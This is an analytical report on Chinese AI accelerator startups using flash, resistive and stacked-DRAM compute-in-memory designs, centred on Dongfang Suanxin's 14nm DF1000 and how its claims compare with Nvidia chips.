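Flash is also slow to write, and its cells wear out after many rewrites. This hardly matters for an earphone's speech model, whose weights may stay the same for years. But a language model keeps a record of earlier tokens that grows with every new one. Attention, the part of the model that relates each new token to the earlier ones, multiplies by the numbers in that record. Flash cannot be written fast enough to hold those numbers, so a flash chip that runs a language model still needs an ordinary processor and ordinary memory for attention.

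### Witinmem's speech chips and their American flash

Witinmem started in October 2017 and chose speech as its first market. Its chief executive, Shaodi Wang, says that in 2019 it became the first company to develop a compute-in-memory chip for audio. Clarke's *China startup Witinmem uses analog flash for compute-in-memory* lists two early products: the WTM1001, an accelerator, and the WTM2101, a complete system on one chip. Volume production of the WTM2101 had begun by early 2022.

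The WTM2101 can recognise hundreds of spoken commands on a current of less than one milliampere, according to Microchip's *Computing-in-Memory Innovator Solves Speech Processing Challenges at the Edge* (2022). An earphone battery of 50 milliampere-hours could supply that current for more than two days, though the radio and loudspeaker would drain it much sooner. Microchip, which supplies the chip's flash technology, also claims that the technology uses 10 to 20 times less power than alternatives, but doesn't specify which ones.

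Hearing aids suit the chip because they run all day on tiny batteries. Chen, in *Chinese AI chip startup Witmem's computing-in-memory SoC chip brings AI to hearing*, describes how the WTM2101 reduces background noise with two microphones, suppresses feedback howl and lets through selected sounds such as a television. The chip uses a 40nm process, several generations older than the 12nm of Houmo's first product. In an article from February 2023, Chen reports annual sales of one million chips and lists earphones, wearables and smart-home products as other uses. These sales are better evidence of a working business than a count of design wins, although a million small speech chips may not bring in much money.

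Witinmem licensed the flash technology in its WTM2101 chip, called memBrain, from Silicon Storage Technology (SST), a Californian subsidiary of the American chipmaker Microchip. memBrain provides the array that stores the weights and does the multiplying, so it was central to the chip. SST's head of licensing called Witinmem its "lead customer". The WTM2101 still depended on American technology, even though its mature production process meant that Witinmem did not need an advanced factory.

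It is unclear whether Witinmem's later designs still depend on memBrain. If Washington or Microchip cut off the licence, Witinmem would probably have to redesign its arrays around another flash cell and retest them. That would take time but should be possible in China, where Flash Billion has worked on its own modified cell that follows Ohm's law more closely.

In early 2023, Witinmem expected to launch its WTM-8 series that year, with 500 to 600 times the computing power of its first product, for processing video at resolutions up to 8K. If the first product was about as fast as Flash Billion's speech chip, the WTM-8 would reach 15 to 18 TOPS, roughly a tenth of Houmo's M50. It is uncertain whether the series reached customers close to that schedule. Even at full speed, it would be a chip for improving pictures, which needs relatively small models.

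Witinmem has also raised far less money than Houmo, at least in the rounds with known amounts. Clarke puts Witinmem's first five rounds at 300 million yuan in total, and the company raised another 200 million in January 2023. Houmo raised several times that combined amount in its November 2026 round alone. The difference makes sense if investors see speech chips as a useful but limited business and language models as a much bigger one.

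### Other chips on mature processes

Flash Billion has the most complete published figures for a commercial flash chip. Qiu describes a voice-recognition chip made on a 90nm process, which leading factories introduced more than twenty years ago. The chip holds 6 megabytes of weights, performs up to 30 billion operations a second (30 GOPS) and draws 2 milliwatts. The company had shipped a million of them by the time of Qiu's presentation.

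If the speed and power figures apply together, the chip delivers 15 TOPS per watt. Houmo's M50 reaches about 16 on the same rough basis, but it almost certainly uses a far newer process and also needs DRAM. This strongly supports the idea that flash computing can make up for older manufacturing processes. However, the M50 is about 5,000 times as fast, and a model with 7 billion weights at one byte each would need nearly 1,200 of Flash Billion's chips just to store it.

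Anker's chip, called Thus, is a more recent example. Heise's *Anker Thus* describes it as a few square millimetres of NOR flash, the type that Flash Billion also uses, with a controller that adjusts the resistance of the cells to represent a model's weights. Anker's audio brand, soundcore, says Thus runs models with millions of weights, compared with hundreds of thousands for traditional earphone chips. Anker advertises a 150-fold increase in computing power over the chip in its own earlier earphones, based on internal tests.

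soundcore also calls Thus the world's first compute-in-memory chip in NOR flash. Flash Billion's million chips make that hard to accept. It is not clear whether Anker designed the array itself or worked with a specialist such as Witinmem, but a factory in Dresden makes the chip. At this size Chinese companies can still use foreign factories, so Thus says little about what China could produce alone.

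The Beijing company PIMCHIP also aimed for low power on a mature process, but it used digital compute-in-memory, as Houmo does, which avoids analog errors. In August 2024 it launched two 28nm chips, the N300 and the S300, for uses including wearables and security cameras. TMTPost's *China Launches First Commercial 28nm Memory-Compute AI Chip* gives an efficiency of 27 TOPS per watt for the chip's core and energy savings of up to 90 per cent on certain tasks.

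PIMCHIP was already planning versions at 22nm and 14nm. Digital arrays gain from each new process. Flash chips can work on old processes but gain little from new ones, because flash cells are difficult to shrink and to combine with the most advanced logic.

### A language model in 3D NAND

NOR flash has too little capacity for large models. 3D NAND, the flash in solid-state drives, is much denser, with cells stacked in a hundred or more layers. China has a major 3D NAND manufacturer, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which the US put on its trade blacklist in 2022. In *一种基于 3D NAND 存储器的存算一体架构及其系统技术协同优化仿真* (2025), 郑, 刘 and colleagues from YMTC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences simulate a language model running inside such a chip.

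Ordinary 3D NAND is badly suited to arithmetic because each block, a large group of cells that the chip handles as a unit, can produce only one sum at a time. All the cells in a block share one source line, the conductor where their currents would add up. 郑 and colleagues propose an extra etching step on the back of the wafer to cut this line into many sections, each of which could produce its own sum. They would then bond a second wafer to the back to carry the amplifiers and converters. The cuts would waste only about 3 per cent of the array, and the rest of the manufacturing process could stay the same.

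Each cell stores a single bit to limit analog errors. An 8-bit weight therefore needs eight cells, and the design keeps a separate copy for each of the input's eight bits, so every weight takes 64 cells. The same 64 cells would hold 24 weights if they were used for ordinary storage at three bits per cell. Even so, the larger of the two models tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fills only 60 per cent of the simulated chip. The simulation covered 32 layers. The real product has 128, which would be enough for about 2.4 billion parameters, so three chips could hold a model with 7 billion.

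Speed is a much bigger problem. The simulated chip generates 20 tokens a second with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 8.5 with the larger one. Both versions of OpenAI's 2019 model are tiny by current standards. With the larger one, the chip processes about 3 billion weights a second. Houmo's M50 can read about 150 billion one-byte weights a second from ordinary DRAM, about 50 times as many. At the simulated rate, a model with 7 billion weights would take more than two seconds per token, or a little under one second if three chips shared the work perfectly.

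The chip no longer has to move weights, but changing the voltages on the array's long input lines delays it. Each change takes 13 microseconds, over 6,000 times as long as the two nanoseconds an ADC needs for each conversion. Most cells are also idle at any moment, because each calculation uses about a tenth of a single layer.

The advertised efficiency is misleading for the same reason. 郑 and colleagues give a peak speed of 4.57 TOPS and efficiencies of 5.93 TOPS per watt for the smaller model and 7.17 for the larger. But generating 20 tokens a second with the smaller model takes only a few billion operations a second, about a thousandth of the peak. Judging by the paper's energy figures, the researchers seem to have divided the peak speed by the average power during generation. If so, the useful work per watt is about a thousandth of the advertised figure.

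A separate CPU or GPU handles attention and several smaller steps, and the simulated speed of 20 tokens a second excludes the time for attention. The power estimate also excludes the digital circuits that combine the partial sums. The predictions matched those of a perfect array only when the current through the cells varied by no more than about 1 per cent. A factory would have to achieve that uniformity across billions of cells, and the cells would have to maintain it as they aged.

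The paper's conclusion refers to a system verification on a Chinese 3D NAND chip, but this was a simulation that used timing and electrical values based on existing products. The paper makes a reasonable case that flash could hold a useful model cheaply, but the design would need to be roughly fifty times as fast to match a small edge chip with ordinary DRAM. A manufacturer could increase the speed with more amplifiers, shorter lines or, as the researchers suggest, several chips in one package.

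### Resistive memory and the comparison with Nvidia

Chinese universities have put much of their effort into resistive memory (RRAM), which stores a number as the electrical resistance of a thin film. It multiplies in the same way as flash but is generally faster to write. Most demonstrations so far are small and specialised.

The best-known result came from Peking University in October 2025, when Sun Zhong and colleagues published an analog solver for sets of linear equations in *Nature Electronics*. News reports described it as up to 1,000 times faster than Nvidia's GPUs. One RRAM circuit produces a rough answer, another helps to calculate the error, and the system repeats the correction until the error is very small. This method gave answers with 24-bit precision from cells that each hold only three bits, which was an important advance because imprecision is the main weakness of analog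 computing.

The evidence for the comparison with Nvidia is much weaker. In the experiments, the researchers solved problems with matrices (tables of numbers) of 16 rows by 16 columns. They projected the thousandfold advantage for larger problems and had not built a system that achieved it. GPUs also perform worst on small matrices, because they gain their speed by working on thousands of rows at once. Most importantly, the solver's advantage is in inverting matrices, which is useful for tasks such as separating wireless signals. Running a language model consists mainly of multiplying by matrices, so the result doesn't show that RRAM could run a chatbot faster than a GPU.

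Other Chinese results are similarly specialised. According to HackerNoon, a Tsinghua University team published a paper in *Science* in 2023 on an RRAM chip that supports on-chip learning. Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世* (2026) describes a thumb-sized chip from another Peking University group that reconstructs the folds of the brain's surface in real time, a task that used to require large computers. Such chips may be useful in medical imaging long before they are useful for language models.

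Chips of this type are also small in scale outside China. The HBM maker SK Hynix has developed a resistive-memory chip for edge devices with the startup TetraMem and the University of Southern California. According to IT之家's *SK海力士联合研发忆阻器AI芯片* (2026), its theoretical peak is about 2.54 TOPS. That is less than a sixtieth of the M50's. SK Hynix faces no comparable equipment restrictions, so export controls are unlikely to be the main reason the Chinese chips are still small in scale.

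熵旋芯智, a startup founded by Lei Kun, is developing compute-in-memory with MRAM, a non-volatile memory that stores bits magnetically. In 财联社's *熵旋芯智雷坤：MRAM存算一体芯片可使AI推理Token成本降低约10倍* (2026), Lei claims that it uses nearly ten times less energy than SRAM and could make tokens about ten times cheaper. Energy savings alone would not cut the cost of a token tenfold, because electricity is only part of that cost, and usually a smaller part than the hardware. The chip would also have to be much cheaper to make or much faster.

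## Dongfang Suanxin and the case for stacked memory in place of advanced nodes and HBM

Flash and resistive-memory chips so far run only small models, and Houmo sells mainly to makers of laptops and office boxes. Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai startup, is aiming at data centres. Its first chip, the DF1000, does ordinary digital arithmetic on 14nm logic and keeps the model's weights in DRAM bonded directly on top. If the design works well enough, a Chinese company could build a competitive accelerator without an advanced logic process or HBM, both of which US export controls deny it.

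Wei Shaojun, the founder and chief executive of Dongfang Suanxin, is a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The company emerged on 1 July 2026 after two years without public communication (Cao, *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls*, 2026). It already employed more than 500 people, according to 快科技's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026). A funding round in April had valued it at 12.3 billion yuan (about 1.8 billion dollars).

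### Wei's argument for 14nm

On 25 November 2025, almost eight months before the DF1000's launch, Wei told an industry summit that 14nm logic combined with 18nm DRAM could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4nm chips. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, Wei argues that China should abandon the American technical route because it lacks access to processes of 5nm and below. TrendForce (2025) adds that the comparison was with Nvidia's training chips and that Wei promised a "fully home-grown supply chain". Although both processes are old, they are at the thresholds where the October 2022 rules cut off American help to Chinese factories.

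A newer process mainly provides faster and more efficient arithmetic, which does little for decode. A Dongfang Suanxin executive told 朱 (2026), in *WAIC·现场*, that only 20 to 30 per cent of a chip's arithmetic capacity may be in use during decode. That figure is about right for an H200 serving roughly 50 users at once. For such work, a chip with half the H200's arithmetic capacity and a third more memory bandwidth should be faster, whatever process its maker used.

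The rest of the work, such as reading long prompts, does depend on arithmetic speed. Here Wei relies on keeping more of the chip busy. Large training runs typically use around 40 per cent of a GPU's peak speed. For an H200, that is about 400 trillion useful operations a second (400 TFLOPS) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. A chip with a peak of 520 TFLOPS could match that if it stayed 76 per cent busy, which would be very high for any accelerator but not impossible in principle.

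Wei also described a hypothetical chip that would deliver 120 TFLOPS at about 60 watts, or 2 TFLOPS per watt. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* is sceptical, noting that there was no evidence that such a chip existed and that Nvidia's B200 achieves 8.33 TFLOPS per watt. But the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, and Wei did not specify a format. In BF16, the B200 is about a quarter as fast, or roughly 2.1 TFLOPS per watt. If Wei meant BF16, Wei was claiming that a 14nm chip could match the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

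The speed is unremarkable for such a process. Nvidia's V100 reached 125 TFLOPS on 12nm in 2017, using a similar 16-bit format. However, the V100 drew 300 watts, five times as much as Wei's chip. Moving data to and from its HBM probably accounted for about 30 of those watts, so eliminating that power use would still leave it at 270. Most of the improvement would have to come from the arithmetic and control circuits rather than from stacked memory, perhaps by running many more of those circuits slowly at a low voltage.

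Wei said in the speech that the new chips would cut the energy use of a data centre running at 10²¹ operations a second by 85 per cent, and its cost to 57 per cent of a conventional design's. At 120 TFLOPS and 60 watts per chip, the data centre would need 8.3 million chips drawing 500 megawatts in total. An 85 per cent saving implies that the conventional version would draw 3,300 megawatts and deliver about 0.3 TFLOPS per watt. An H200 delivers 1.4, so a data centre full of them would need only about 700 megawatts. Wei must have been comparing the design with something much less efficient, such as conventional chips on an equally old process or Intel's Xeon processors, which Tom's Hardware mentions as a comparison in the speech. Against the H200, the saving would be nearer 30 per cent, and that still assumes the 60-watt figure is right.

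### How two wafers become one chip

A conventional accelerator has its HBM beside the processor, and the two communicate through wires in a base layer underneath. Dongfang Suanxin instead joins an entire wafer of DRAM to an entire wafer of logic before cutting out individual chips. The usual procedure for such wafer-level hybrid bonding is as follows:

1. The factory finishes both wafers and covers each with a layer of glass-like silicon oxide, in which it embeds tiny copper pads.
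2. Polishing machines flatten the surfaces to within a few nanometres, leaving the copper very slightly lower than the oxide.
3. A plasma treatment makes the oxide surfaces chemically active, so that they will stick to each other.
4. A bonding machine aligns the wafers face to face, to a fraction of the distance between pads, and presses them together at room temperature. The oxide holds them in place.
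5. An oven heats the pair to a few hundred degrees. Copper expands more than oxide does, so opposite pads meet and fuse.
6. The factory grinds one wafer thin from the back, adds the connections that lead out to the package, and cuts the pair into chips.

The surfaces have to be extremely clean, because one dust particle can hold the wafers apart over an area much larger than itself. To add a second layer of DRAM, the factory has to bond another wafer and run vertical connections through the first.

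The pitch is the distance between the centres of adjacent pads. Pads in a square grid with pitch *p* have a density of 1/*p*², so halving the pitch allows four times as many connections.

| Type of connection | Approximate pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Fine solder bumps | 50 µm | 400 |
| Coarse hybrid bonding | 10 µm | 10,000 |
| Fine hybrid bonding | 3 µm | 110,000 |
| Pitch at the top of the DF1000's claimed range | 1 µm | 1,000,000 |

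Dongfang Suanxin claims its connections have a pitch below one micrometre, and that moving from micrometre to sub-micrometre pitch gives ten times as many connections and five times the bandwidth at the same memory capacity. ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026) reports these figures but does not identify the older design used for comparison. The tenfold increase would fit a reduction in pitch from about 3 to 1 µm.

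Bandwidth is the number of data connections times the speed of each. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second through about 6,000 data wires, each of which carries over 6 billion bits a second. A bonded chip can use slower connections because it has so many. With connections that each carry 1 billion bits a second, the DF1000 would need 51,200 of them to reach its 6.4 terabytes a second. At a 1 µm pitch, they would occupy only about a twentieth of a square millimetre. Well before the pitch gets that fine, the speed at which the DRAM can retrieve data limits bandwidth. A still finer pitch therefore adds little bandwidth unless the designer also divides the DRAM into more sections that work at the same time.

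Short connections also save energy, because the chip has to charge or discharge a wire each time it switches between 0 and 1, and a longer wire holds more charge. Slow connections save energy too, since they don't need the complex circuits that keep very fast signals readable. The following table shows how much power the DF1000 would use to move data at its full bandwidth, for different amounts of energy per bit (in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule).

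| Memory connection | Energy per bit | Power at 6.4 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, rough typical value | 4 pJ | 205 W |
| Alibaba's bonded DRAM, 2022 | 0.88 pJ | 45 W |
| AMD's 3D V-Cache, connection only | 0.05 pJ | 3 W |

The V-Cache figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which suggests that Wei was hoping for something similar. That figure covers only the link between an AMD processor and a bonded SRAM die, not the energy needed to read a DRAM cell, so Alibaba's figure is a better guide. A saving of about 160 watts would be valuable in an accelerator that draws several hundred watts, particularly during decode.

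### What Alibaba measured in 2022

Chinese engineers had built a chip of this kind four years before the DF1000. At the chip conference ISSCC in 2022, a team from Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, presented a 55nm logic die bonded to 25nm DRAM, with a bonding pitch of about 3 µm. Its bandwidth was 1.38 terabytes a second, more than a quarter of the H200's. Both dies were made on far older processes than Wei's. The team designed the chip for recommendation systems, which choose products to show shoppers and spend most of their time looking things up in huge tables. Alibaba said the chip was about ten times as fast as a conventional processor with separate DRAM and up to 300 times as energy-efficient.

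Those gains were over a CPU, on a task with heavy memory access and little arithmetic. The same gains can't be expected over a GPU with HBM running a language model. The bandwidth would still apply, because it depends on the bonded memory rather than the program. The Alibaba die measured about 600 square millimetres, so DRAM with the same bandwidth per area would need about 2,800 square millimetres to supply 6.4 terabytes a second. That is a lot of silicon, but it would fit on four large dies in one package, so the bandwidth is the easiest to believe of the figures announced for the DF1000.

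Alibaba's chip demonstrated wafer-level bonding of DRAM to logic before the DF1000, although 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026) claims that the DF1000 is the first Chinese AI chip to use the technique. The DF1000 may be the first large Chinese AI chip of this kind that a company has prepared for sale.

### Hardware that software rearranges

The second half of Dongfang Suanxin's approach is the "software-defined chip", which came out of Tsinghua's Institute of Microelectronics. A GPU runs a program as a series of instructions. Its arithmetic units read numbers from nearby storage, carry out one instruction, store the results and read them again for the next. In a software-defined, or reconfigurable, chip, a compiler assigns different steps of the calculation to different units in a grid and sets the connections between them, so that results pass directly from one unit to the next.

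Suppose part of a model multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Three neighbouring units can each do one step, like stations on an assembly line. While the third unit works on one number, the second works on the next and the first on the one after that. When the chip finishes this part of the model, it loads a different arrangement and uses the same units for other operations.

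TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) describes the two ideas as spatial parallelism and time-division multiplexing. Together they could save energy on storing intermediate results and keep more units busy. The gain over a well-programmed GPU is probably smaller than this description suggests, since GPU programmers already combine steps to avoid storing every result. And if the compiler arranges the work poorly, many units will sit idle.

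At the launch, Guo Wei, a vice-president of Dongfang Suanxin, credited the software-defined design with reaching 520 TFLOPS on 14nm (金, 2026, *全球首颗软件定义近存计算3D芯片在上海发布*). But reconfiguration mainly determines how much of a chip's peak speed a program can use. It can raise the peak only indirectly, if the simpler control circuits leave more room for arithmetic circuits.

Developers also have to be willing to use the chip. Wei has called the dominance of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, a key risk for every alternative. Dongfang Suanxin has written its own compiler and libraries and says that they work with the main AI frameworks. *东方算芯和其他国产AI芯片比，核心优势到底是啥呀？* (赛博工位, 2026) repeats the company's example of Step 130B, a large language model that took seven days to adapt for training on the chip. That is quick for new hardware, but the company's own engineers presumably did much of the work, and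 a customer with an unusual model might take far longer.

### Heat, lost chips and limited capacity

朱 describes the DF1000 as having its logic at the bottom and its DRAM on top, so most of the heat from the logic has to pass through the DRAM to reach the cooler. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks faster at higher temperatures. Above about 85°C, standard DRAM has to refresh twice as often, which takes time and energy away from useful reads. A logic chip can run hotter than that without trouble.

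The designer can respond by running the logic more slowly or spreading it over a larger area. Neither is attractive on 14nm, where each operation already takes more energy and space than on 4nm. Based on the savings TSMC advertised for its successive processes, a 4nm-class circuit needs roughly a quarter to a third of the power of a 16nm one at the same speed. Putting the logic on top would help with cooling, but power and outside signals would then have to pass through the memory.

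Stacking whole wafers also wastes good silicon. HBM makers can test their DRAM dies and stack only the good ones. Wafer-level bonding joins every die on one wafer to whichever die lies opposite, so one bad die, whether logic or DRAM, ruins the good ones bonded to it. If 80 per cent of the logic dies work, 90 per cent of the DRAM dies work and 95 per cent of the bonds succeed, only 68 per cent of the finished chips will work. With four layers of DRAM at the same rates, that falls to 43 per cent. Actual yields are higher than this simple multiplication gives, because DRAM has spare rows to replace faulty ones and designers can switch off defective parts of the logic. Wei has acknowledged that stacking several layers often lowers yields.

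Capacity may be the hardest limit to escape. HBM makers can stack eight or twelve layers, and a chip designer can place several stacks around the processor. Bonded DRAM is limited to the area of the logic die beneath it, multiplied by the number of layers. Alibaba's chip stored 64 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, one layer over a die of nearly the maximum size, 800 square millimetres, would hold 6.4 gigabytes, compared with the H200's 141 gigabytes. Ordinary 18nm-class DRAM stores perhaps three times as much in the same area, which would give about 20 gigabytes, but a high-bandwidth version has to give up some of that space for extra circuits.

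Dongfang Suanxin prefers to compare its memory with the SRAM in the LPU, an inference chip that Nvidia took over from the startup Groq. According to Zhu, the latest LPU has a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, over 20 times the DF1000's, but holds only 500 megabytes. A rack of 256 LPUs holds 128 gigabytes, too little for the full versions of today's leading large models. The DF1000 holds more per chip than an LPU. The comparison with HBM matters more to a buyer choosing between accelerators, but for that comparison the company describes its capacity only as "large".

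### The DF1000's published figures

Dongfang Suanxin launched the DF1000 in Shanghai on 13 July 2026. *Nvidia’s future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) lists the company's announced specifications as 520 TFLOPS in BF16, 6.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 900 gigabytes a second for links between chips. Launch reports don't give the memory capacity or power consumption, and no outside laboratory has published measurements of the chip.

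| Chip | Process | BF16 speed (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF1000 | 14nm | 520 | 6.4 TB/s | Unpublished at launch |
| Nvidia H100 | 4nm | 989 | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 4nm | 989 | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 4nm | about 2,500 | 8 TB/s | about 190 GB |
| DF2000 (planned) | 14nm | 1,000 | 15 TB/s | Unknown |
| DF3000 (planned) | Unknown | 2,000 | 20 TB/s | Unknown |

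A few days after the launch, the company's stand at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai carried the slogan "14nm≈4nm", as 东方财富网's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026) reports. Whether the slogan is accurate depends largely on which 4nm chip is used for comparison. The DF1000 has about 53 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed and 33 per cent more bandwidth, so the two could be roughly equal for some work. Nvidia's B200, made on a version of the same process as the H200, is nearly five times as fast as the DF1000 at arithmetic and also has more bandwidth. The conference gave the DF1000 one of its four top awards, which recognise promising technology and don't involve a published performance test.

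The DF1000's 520 TFLOPS is slightly more than four times the V100's speed, and the V100 already used an 815-square-millimetre die on a comparable process. A specialised chip can fit in more arithmetic units than a GPU, but it would be surprising if one 14nm die reached 520 TFLOPS. The DF1000 more likely combines several dies, perhaps four with about 130 TFLOPS each, which would be close to the hypothetical chip in Wei's speech.

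If so, the total area might be around 3,200 square millimetres. One layer of DRAM covering that area would hold about 26 gigabytes at Alibaba's density and 80 gigabytes at that of ordinary 18nm DRAM. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each needs 70 gigabytes, so it might fit on a single card at the higher density but not at the lower. A second layer would double the capacity but produce more heat and reduce yields.

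The power consumption is even harder to guess. The DF1000 would draw 260 watts at the 2 TFLOPS per watt that Wei described, and about 1,250 watts at the V100's efficiency. Dongfang Suanxin sells an eight-card server in air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions. Air cooling makes the highest figures unlikely but doesn't narrow the range much, since manufacturers also sell air-cooled servers with 1,000-watt B200s. A draw of 700 watts might be acceptable for a Chinese data centre with cheap electricity, but it would contradict the idea that stacking makes a 14nm chip as efficient as a 4nm one.

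ServerNews also reports a speed of up to 500 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. One DF1000 could not generate a single reply that fast by ordinary decoding. Even with the weights compressed to four bits each, the chip would have to read 35 gigabytes per token, which limits it to about 180 tokens a second. The 500 figure may be a total for several simultaneous users or several cards. As a total for one card with many users, it would be modest, because each reading of the weights could produce dozens of tokens.

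Wei's cost claim is also difficult to check because the company has not published a price. The parts are plausibly cheaper, since a 14nm wafer costs perhaps a quarter as much as a 4nm one and the chip avoids the considerable cost of HBM. But the DF1000 probably needs several times as much logic area per unit of arithmetic as an H200, and its cost also includes the DRAM wafers, the bonding and the chips lost in production.

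### From launch to delivery

Dongfang Suanxin's statements about production are not quite consistent. At the launch, the company described the chip as ready for mass production and said shipments would begin by the end of 2026. Four days later, according to 东方财富网, staff at the conference said volume deliveries had already started. They may have meant early units for partners. In mid-October, the company still expected to deliver its first cluster on the scale of a thousand cards at the end of the year, according to 网易's *7天适配大模型、年底千卡级集群交付* (2026).

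There is some evidence that the hardware works. 赛博工位 writes that a cluster of 128 cards trained for 72 hours without interruption, and that a public test at a Shanghai industrial fair in October showed that the bandwidth especially helps sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Such a training run would show that the chips, links and software work together, which many accelerator startups never achieve. But the account is promotional and gives no training speeds.

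A thousand DF1000s would have the peak arithmetic speed of about 530 H200s. Several large Chinese internet companies already have many times that number, so the planned cluster would be a serious trial but not yet a significant source of computing power. The company has not named the buyer. Its investors include funds linked to Xiaomi, Meituan and Didi, which could all use such chips, but the investments don't show that any of the three placed the order.

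TrendForce and 快科技 both expect the DF2000 in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the DF3000 in late 2027, while ServerNews puts the DF3000 in 2028. Wei told China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) that the next generation would tape out, meaning its design would go to the factory, by the end of 2026. A factory typically needs several months to produce the first chips from a new design, and testing takes longer still. A DF2000 launch in 2026 would therefore be only an announcement, and volume production is unlikely before late 2027.

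Dongfang Suanxin wants the DF2000 to surpass Nvidia's H200 and the DF3000 to compete with the B300. The DF2000's planned 1,000 TFLOPS would just exceed the H200's 989. Since the chip is to stay on 14nm, most of that doubling would have to come from extra silicon or a denser layout. The DF3000's 4-bit target of 8,000 TFLOPS is only a little over half of what the B300 already delivers, although the DF3000's planned bandwidth is far higher. According to TrendForce, Wei called limited access to advanced processes the Chinese industry's fundamental constraint and its ultimate performance ceiling. The published figures support this much more modest position better than they support the slogan on the company's stand.

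### Other startups that stack DRAM

Several younger companies are pursuing similar designs, mostly for inference.

| Company | Design | Recent funding | Production status or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfang Suanxin | DRAM bonded to reconfigurable 14nm logic | Valued at 12.3 billion yuan in April 2026 | First shipments due by the end of 2026 |
| Suanmiao | DRAM wafer stacked on a logic wafer | Nearly 2 billion yuan in a year | Volume production expected in 2027 |
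| Nano-core Chip | Stacked near-memory computing combined with CIM | Over 2 billion yuan in two rounds | First volume shipments planned for early 2027 |
| MemSilicon | Memory and computation designed together for large models | Over 400 million yuan | Unclear |
| Guangyu Xinchen | Stacked near-memory chips for edge devices | Unclear | "Mass-production deployment", according to the company |

Suanmiao's method is the closest to Dongfang Suanxin's. Its founder, Wang Fuquan, announced in October 2026 that new funding had valued the company at 12 billion yuan, according to 财新网's *国产芯片公司算苗科技一年融资近20亿元 预计第一代产品2027年量产* (2026). Investment companies belonging to the Beijing city and district governments led the rounds. Investors value Suanmiao almost as highly as Dongfang Suanxin, although Suanmiao's first product is not yet in volume production. They seem to be paying more for the general approach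 and a share of an inference market that Nvidia can barely reach than for anything either company has sold.

Nano-core Chip, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a Peking University research institute, only partly belongs in this group. TechNode's *AI inference chip startup Nano-core Chip raises over RMB 1 billion* (2026) reports that the company combines stacked near-memory computing, compute-in-memory and processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that requires no licence from Arm or Intel. This approach resembles Houmo's A20 and requires mastering two difficult techniques at once. The company has sent three designs to the factory, for use in edge devices and data centres.

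MemSilicon has raised more than 400 million yuan and appointed the chip-industry veteran Lu Tao as chief executive, according to DoNews' *MemSilicon*. It is also targeting large-model inference, but it has a fraction of its rivals' money, and a data-centre chip and its software can easily cost more to develop than MemSilicon has raised.

Guangyu Xinchen may reach customers first, with an easier product. In August 2026 the Shanghai company said its TC1000 series had moved from tests of the first silicon to "mass-production deployment" (Hsiao 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*). The TC1000 is a small chip for edge devices, so it produces less heat than a data-centre chip and each defect spoils less of the wafer. It also needs far less memory. Stacked DRAM could therefore succeed in laptops and robots even if it runs too hot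 or holds too little data for data centres, and Guangyu Xinchen would then compete directly with Houmo.

### Stacking at Huawei and abroad

In late May 2026 Huawei proposed a related approach, the "Tau Scaling Law", which Cao describes as an engineering principle for achieving the equivalent of higher transistor density through three-dimensional design. Huawei hopes this will make up for the equipment controls, which obstruct the traditional method of increasing density by shrinking transistors.

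Dongfang Suanxin stacks memory on logic to shorten the distance data travels, while Huawei wants to fit more transistors above each square millimetre of the package. Extra layers of logic would add computing capacity, which bonded DRAM doesn't. But the energy each transistor uses would still depend on its manufacturing process, and the heat would have to escape through a thicker stack. A "law" of this sort is also a target that engineers set themselves, as Moore's Law partly was, so calling it a law isn't evidence that they will meet it.

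Foreign companies are developing the same techniques and don't have to stay on old processes. VLSI Symposium's *VLSI2026 Technical Tipsheet Simplified Chinese* (2026) lists work by SAIMEMORY, Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC on high-bandwidth DRAM made by hybrid bonding, and by Kioxia and Sandisk on flash made from two bonded wafers of memory cells. In *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026), TechInsights expects competition in memory to depend more on who can stack, bond and validate chips than on who can shrink them. Nvidia could eventually combine stacked memory with an advanced node by bonding DRAM to 2nm logic.

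Stacking may therefore help China catch up with the H200 but still leave it behind whatever Nvidia sells by then. Within China, Dongfang Suanxin's more relevant rival is Huawei. If Huawei's plans also depend on hybrid bonding inside China, Dongfang Suanxin will have to compete with a much larger company for the same machines and factory capacity.

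## What the Chinese state has said and funded

The startups that stack memory on logic present this design as a way around the export controls. Parts of the Chinese state have endorsed the idea and bought shares in several of the companies, but the central government's main published plans set no target or budget for storage-compute integration. The known state funding is small compared with what China has spent on memory factories.

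### One line in the Five-Year Plan

The most important endorsement is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. A box on new industries lists the priorities for integrated circuits, starting with mature processes, advanced processes, equipment, materials, processors and high-density memory, followed by special semiconductors such as gallium oxide and diamond. The entry ends with an instruction to officials to promote "breakthroughs and applications" in storage-compute integration, three-dimensional integration and the combination of optics with electronics.

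The plan attaches no number, deadline or money to that sentence. None of its 20 headline indicators, which include growth in research spending of more than 7 per cent a year, measures chips. The mention still helps startups, because ministries and local governments write their own programmes to match the national plan. A company in a category the plan names can more easily justify a request for their support.

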